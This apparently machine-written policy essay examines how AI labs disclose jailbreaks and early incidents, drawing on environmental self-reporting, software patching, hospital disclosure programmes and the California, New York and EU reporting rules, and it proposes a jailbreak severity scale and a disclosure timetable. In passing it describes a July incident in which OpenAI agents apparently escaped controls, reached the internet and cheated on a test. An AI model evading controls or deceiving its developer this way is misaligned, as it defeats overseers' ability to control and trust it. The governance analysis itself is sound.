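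*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and argues that the differences between the fields can be instructive. One difference is that most American utilities had a local monopoly in 1979, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI labs would have more to lose because they compete for the same customers.

### Companies that reported their own pollution violations

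In the early 1990s American companies complained that being honest about pollution cost them money. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes how some firms audited themselves, corrected violations that regulators might never have found, and then received large fines for them. Several states responded by letting companies keep audit documents out of court. In 1995 the EPA made a narrower concession, offering to waive or reduce penalties for a company that promptly disclosed a violation, corrected it and took steps to prevent another. The offer excluded repeated violations and any that had caused serious harm.

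Economists had already explained why a regulator might gain from such a bargain. Kaplow and Shavell (1991) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that it saves the cost of finding offenders who come forward. Offenders also face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. But in a model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, reducing the punishment for companies that report themselves lowers the chance of a crime only up to a point. Larger reductions eventually raise it, presumably because a company can then offend and confess with little punishment.

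Toffel and Short studied the EPA's policy by matching 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others that had not, for a total of 19,986 facilities. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two years before the disclosure. Toffel and Short then compared how the number of Clean Air Act inspections and the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks, changed in each group over the next five years.

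| Facilities that disclosed | Accidental releases, compared with similar facilities | Inspections, compared with similar facilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Those with a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Those with a recent citation | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Regulators therefore seem to have rewarded candour, though only from companies they already had reason to trust. The EPA had not promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another would be more suspicious, on the theory that one mistake suggests others. The fall in releases indicates that the lighter scrutiny was mostly deserved. In the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short also concluded that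 the lighter scrutiny was warranted.

This is the strongest of the quantitative studies because it has a comparison group, and the two groups followed similar trends before the disclosures. But companies chose whether to disclose, and matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. A new manager who cared about compliance might have reported old violations and also fixed leaking tanks. In that case the disclosure would be a sign of better management rather than the cause of fewer spills. Regulators could still use disclosures to decide which companies to inspect, but forcing a badly run company to disclose might not reduce its spills.

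Other research is less encouraging. Toffel and Short acknowledge that most studies of self-regulation find little measurable improvement. But they suggest that confessing to a violation reveals more about a company than signing a code of conduct does, because a company with much to hide would avoid the regulator's attention. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that environmental auditing had no significant long-term effect on whether hazardous waste producers in Michigan obeyed the law.

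The disclosed violations were also mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping, and speculated that some firms might disclose small violations to distract regulators from larger ones. The 17% figure is therefore a poor guide to how officials would treat a company that disclosed something alarming.

### How publication affects software repairs

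Software companies often have less choice about disclosure, because outsiders find many of the flaws in their products and can publish them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) measured how publishing a flaw affected the time companies took to release a patch. It used records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to software makers and later publishes them.

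In the final, 2010 version of the study, the chance that a company would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public. In the 2006 version, Arora and colleagues estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than makers of proprietary software. Companies were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers thought this might be because the centre had closer contacts with software makers and provided valuable technical analysis.

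These results suggest that a company tends to fix a problem faster once its customers know about it. They are weaker evidence about a company that volunteers the information, since it may already have a fix ready and can choose when to disclose. The people who published flaws may also have picked ones that were easier to fix, although the researchers adjusted for several differences between flaws.

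Releasing a patch faster may not reduce attacks, because publication informs attackers as well as customers, and many customers install patches late. In a separate study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. This is the main argument for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. The maker has time to prepare a patch but cannot delay indefinitely.

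### Malpractice claims at a Michigan hospital system

American hospitals traditionally feared that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate injuries itself, tell patients when its care had been at fault, apologise and offer compensation. It still defended care it considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims before and after the system fully adopted this approach.

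| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The monthly cost of liability also fell by about 59%. This is good evidence against the worry that admitting errors would lead to a flood of claims, at least in a hospital system like Michigan's, but much weaker evidence that disclosure caused the fall. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system also employed its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could make an offer without negotiating with several other parties. One of the researchers, Richard Boothman, had led the programme.

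Lower costs are not necessarily good for patients either. Spending on compensation fell by about as much as total costs. It may have fallen because fewer patients were injured, fewer brought weak claims, or some accepted less than a court would have awarded. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

A later study had a stronger design and found smaller benefits. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. New claims and legal defence costs improved relative to earlier trends at some of the four, while most other outcomes did not change significantly. Liability trends did not worsen at any of them. A hospital could reasonably conclude that disclosure was unlikely to raise its costs, but it shouldn't expect to save as much as Michigan did.

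Hospitals also have an advantage over many companies because they usually know which patient they have injured and can offer that person an explanation and money. A company that discloses a near miss may have no victim to compensate, and the disclosure alerts regulators, competitors and customers to a problem they had not known about.

### The missing evidence on regulation

None of these studies measured whether disclosure makes a new law more or less likely. A company that discloses a failure might get gentler treatment from its regulator and still give legislators a reason to write a stricter law.

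A new law normally covers the whole industry, so comparing companies would not show whether disclosing failures affects regulation. If one company's disclosure led to a licensing rule, competitors that had disclosed nothing would need licences too, and the study would find no difference between them. Researchers would have to compare industries or states with different disclosure practices, and these differ in many other ways. They would also need to know about failures that companies successfully concealed. Otherwise they could compare disclosed failures only with failures that became public in some other way, which would overstate the risk of staying silent.

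Confidential reports can lead to new rules, as they have in aviation. Pilots who wrote to NASA about distractions in the cockpit helped bring about a rule that bound every airline crew, though the FAA already had the authority to make it. Reports could also reveal that a regulator lacks authority. Bommasani and colleagues expect existing agencies to be able to address some of the risks that reports of AI harm uncover, but say that a review of the agencies' powers may identify gaps that require new powers. If that happened, candour would have led to regulation by showing officials a danger early, as its supporters wanted. Companies that disclose in the hope of avoiding regulation might see that result as a failure.

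## How AI labs should disclose jailbreaks and handle early incidents

A lab that found a jailbreak in its own model in December 2026 would have almost no legal duty to tell anyone if the jailbreak had caused no harm. California, New York and the European Union have passed rules on reporting AI incidents, but most of them apply only after somebody has been harmed. Labs therefore have to decide for themselves what to disclose, and evidence from other industries can help.

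### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

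- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

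A harmless jailbreak fits none of these. Three of them require actual harm, and the rule on deception applies only when a model deceives its developer. Even some very harmful jailbreaks may not qualify. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to help with a billion-dollar attack, the developer could argue that a human was in charge and that it didn't have to report the incident. The rule on stolen weights is also narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggested, because property damage counts only in the Act's separate protections for whistleblowers.

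The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody was injured, but California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents were cheating on a test and that this did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

The Act also covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers above that threshold in January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

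A covered lab that keeps a jailbreak quiet can still break the Act in other ways. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that knew of a jailbreak exposing such a risk could not keep telling the public that its safeguards worked. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow its own published safety framework. If it promises there to report jailbreaks, breaking that promise can cost it up to $1 million per violation. A covered lab also may not stop the staff responsible for handling catastrophic risks from telling the Attorney General or federal officials about a specific and substantial danger.

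New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report them. That period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts at discovery (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*, amended text). The difference could matter at a company like OpenAI, where one team saw agents reaching the internet in May and others didn't understand the problem until July. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, but many of its duties don't begin until 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

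The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The longest deadline is 15 days. After the initial report, companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

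The European reporting duty extends to harm that a model is "reasonably suspected" to have caused, so a company cannot wait for proof (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The duty still requires harm or a serious breach, and a harmless jailbreak would not normally involve either. Companies that sign the code must also give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents, so they may hear about more jailbreaks than they have to report.

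Critics doubt that the California law will reveal even the incidents it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, more favourably call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

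### The draft severity scale

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

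- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for work at an expert's level, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
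- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop at CJS-0. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can later raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if it became more dangerous in combination with another weakness. This rule stops a lab from arguing down an inconvenient total, although the lab could still set the four scores too low.

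Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging program used in much other software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the other three axes would have counted too. Assessors would also have had reason to raise the level, because the flaw was new and the software was widely used. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 however easy the technique was to use.

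This is a sensible way to measure danger because it depends on what an attacker gains, not how alarming the output looks. It would also give the June jailbreak a low score, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic made that argument during its dispute with the government and then built it into the scale. The argument may well be right, but other companies should also test the scale on cases where a correct score would embarrass Anthropic.

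The moving baseline could understate the danger of new jailbreaks if safeguards are weak across the industry. Each lab could point out that its competitors' models already gave the same help, so every new jailbreak would score zero while the public became less safe. One solution would be to exclude from the baseline any help that rival models give only when jailbroken.

A more basic objection is that developers would grade their own failures. They hold most of the evidence, and a high score could cost them sales or lead to a government order. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA rate each jailbreak's severity instead. They would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Their scale would also measure whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task an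 agent carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this.

Government grading has its own problems. CNAS would have the agencies authorise public disclosure, which would also let them delay it. The NSA exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer secrecy. In June, officials acted on findings they never published. A lab and an independent evaluator could instead separately score each jailbreak and later publish both scores, which would reveal any large disagreement.

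Whoever grades jailbreaks will need to do it often. CNAS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Officials who treated every such finding as an emergency would have little time for other work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades. CVSS mainly describes how severe a software flaw is, and many teams now also use other tools to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. A jailbreak score would probably need similar tools alongside it. The current draft also covers only cybersecurity, so it could not grade a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon.

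### Four disclosure policies

A lab can publish a jailbreak immediately, agree on a timetable with the person who found it, tell the government before anyone else, or say nothing. The table compares these policies using inferences from other industries and a few AI cases, because nobody has measured how they compare for jailbreaks.

| Policy | Speed of repair | Risk of misuse | Public trust | Regulatory risk |
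|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Probably fastest | High until the fix works | Good, unless someone exploits the jailbreak | High, since officials and the public react together |
| Coordinated disclosure | Fast if the deadline is firm | Fairly low | Good once the account appears | Moderate |
| Government first | Depends on how well officials and the lab cooperate | Low if the details stay secret | Weak until outsiders can check the claims | Uncertain, because officials may help or may issue an order |
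| Silence | Probably slowest | Unknown, since others may find the jailbreak | Poor if the secret comes out | Low at first, severe after exposure |

The software studies by Arora and colleagues support setting a deadline, although a patch can prompt attacks before every customer has installed it. That danger should be smaller for a jailbreak of a model that runs on the lab's own computers, because every user gets an improved safeguard at once. Models that people download and run themselves lack this advantage, because users can keep the old copy.

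Jailbreaks are also harder to find and patch than software flaws, as Anthropic acknowledges. A lab may block the exact wording in a report and miss a slightly different version. It should therefore ask outsiders to try variations before it publishes anything, and should sometimes get more time to fix the problem than a software company would.

Telling the government first has the most uncertain results. Officials can test a jailbreak on several companies' models and warn hospitals or power grid operators. But they can restrict a model before anyone agrees on how serious the problem is. In June, Amazon went to officials, so Anthropic faced the regulatory risk of a disclosure it had not made.

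For most jailbreaks, coordinated disclosure with an early, confidential report to CAISI is probably the best policy. It gives the lab time to fix the model, and officials hear about the problem from the lab rather than from a competitor or a newspaper. Immediate publication makes more sense when attackers are already using the technique, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

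The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, is an unusually clear example of telling the government first. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both informed the US government before announcing anything. They did not identify the algorithms or explain their methods. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

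Secrecy is easier to justify here than for a typical jailbreak. A lab can repair its own safeguards within days, but neither company can replace the cryptography in millions of other people's systems. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers long before most of those systems could be updated. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up their switch to new cryptography.

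Secrecy also caused problems. People who run computer systems could not tell which ones to replace first, and outside researchers could not check the claims. Britain's cybersecurity agency helped with verification by confirming that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That confirmation is valuable, but the US government had briefed the agency. Secrecy didn't prevent alarm either. Bloomingbit (2026) reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times had reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

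Two companies reached similar results separately, so others may soon do the same, which limits how long secrecy can help. The companies' approach would be easier to trust if they named a date, or a stage in the switch to new standards, after which they would publish the methods. The statement concerned flaws in other people's systems, so it offers little evidence of how officials treat a lab that admits a flaw in its own.

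### Safe harbour and shared reporting

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who report a flaw or error in good faith. Outside researchers need one because testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added proposals for a standard report form and a system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect. One jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so telling only one developer may leave the others exposed.

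Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. It invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But a programme run by one company for one model doesn't solve the problem of flaws shared across models. The government's clearinghouse under the June order could help solve it if officials explicitly extended its scope from software flaws to jailbreaks.

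The labs themselves have weaker protection when they report to a government. California keeps reports of critical safety incidents out of its public records, but a harmless jailbreak is not a critical safety incident under the Act, so a lab that voluntarily reported one could not be sure the exemption applied. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

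Legislators could treat harmless jailbreaks the way aviation treats near misses. A lab that reported one promptly would not be fined for the lapse that allowed it. This safe harbour would not cover deliberate violations, repeated failures or incidents that had already hurt someone. Officials could still restrict a dangerous model, so that protecting labs from punishment would not leave the public exposed. As in aviation, the reports should go to a body that cannot punish the lab. Labs may be reluctant to confide in CAISI because it sits in the department that issued the June order.

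Congress had not passed a general AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). But the California, New York and Illinois laws let state officials accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules. A single national channel could therefore replace several state reports without those states having to amend their laws, as long as its rules were at least roughly as strict as theirs.

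### A medium-severity jailbreak from report to publication

Suppose an outside researcher finds a jailbreak in a widely used model that runs on its developer's computers. The jailbreak gives moderately skilled attackers useful help against several kinds of software, but it often fails, and using it takes considerable skill with AI models. Nobody has published it, and its provisional score is CJS-2. The timetable below is illustrative, since no study has found the ideal number of days.

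1. **Day 0.** The researcher uses the lab's reporting channel. The lab confirms that it has the report and promises in writing not to sue her or close her account if she follows the agreed rules. Only she and a small response team know the details. Fifty years of confidential aviation reports suggest that such promises encourage people to come forward.
2. **Day 1.** The team reproduces the jailbreak, searches usage records for signs of misuse and informs senior managers and lawyers. OpenAI's missed warnings before July are a reason to tell managers early. If the records show serious harm, the lab follows the legal deadlines instead of this timetable.
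3. **Day 2.** The lab sends CAISI and an independent evaluator the score, the evidence and a list of what it doesn't yet know. It puts the worst facts at the top of a written report, because Cruise relied on officials to notice them in a video. It also says what it would do if the score rose, including whether it would pause the model.
4. **Days 2 to 5.** The lab temporarily tightens the relevant safeguards and warns customers that some legitimate requests may fail. It asks other labs, in confidence, to check their own models. Before the crash of TWA Flight 514, United had warned only its own pilots about the misleading clearance.
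5. **By day 14.** The lab installs a lasting fix. The researcher, CAISI and the evaluator all try to get around it, including with variations on the original technique. CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 are a precedent.
6. **Day 30.** The lab tells the public what the jailbreak made possible, how serious it was, how long it was open and whether anyone is known to have misused it. It also explains how the fix affects ordinary users. It leaves out the technique. The software studies support a firm deadline, and the hospital studies suggest that admitting a mistake need not lead to a flood of claims.
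7. **Day 90.** The lab reports whether the fix has held and gives vetted researchers more technical detail. It also sends an anonymised account to a shared database, much as NASA publishes selected reports from pilots.

If someone posted the technique online on day 10, its discoverability score would jump. The lab should then recalculate the severity, tell CAISI the same day and publish a short warning without waiting for day 30. If the fix were late, the lab should have to get the evaluator's agreement to extend the deadline. Otherwise it could keep the jailbreak secret indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

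After a loss of control like the July break-in, the lab should stop the test, preserve the agents' records and warn anyone whose systems may be affected before it works out the cause or a severity score. It should also let outside investigators choose which dates and systems to examine, which OpenAI did not do.

### The risk of speaking up

Cruise lost its permits partly because it left out the most important fact about a crash. Anthropic's open warnings may have made officials more willing to shut down Fable 5. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a lab will be harmed whether it discloses information or withholds it.

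But Cruise withheld facts about a particular accident, while Anthropic had warned only in general terms and had not reported the jailbreak. So the June case is weak evidence against labs reporting their own incidents, though it may make them warier of giving general warnings.

Saying less about what their models can do would be a poor response for labs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Saying less would also deprive officials and other companies of information they need to prepare.

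A better response is for the lab and the government to agree, before a model's release, on what would justify a pause. Anthropic and the government had no such rule for Fable 5, so they had to argue about it by phone in one afternoon. With an agreed scale, they would at least have argued about a score and the evidence for it.

The agreement should not require a pause after every report, because a competitor could then take a model offline by submitting a weak one. A lab might instead pause only the affected abilities if an independent tester cannot rule out a high or critical score within a day. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it would disrupt users much less than the 18 days when nobody could use Fable 5.

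Officials also have to give labs a reason to be candid. If a lab's honest report can lead to an order with no published evidence, no end date and no clear way to appeal, other labs will be tempted to disclose only what the law requires.

Even a well-handled disclosure may lead to stricter rules for the whole industry, and no lab can negotiate a guarantee against that. But staying silent may not prevent those rules either, because customers, competitors or the lab's own employees may find the same jailbreak.
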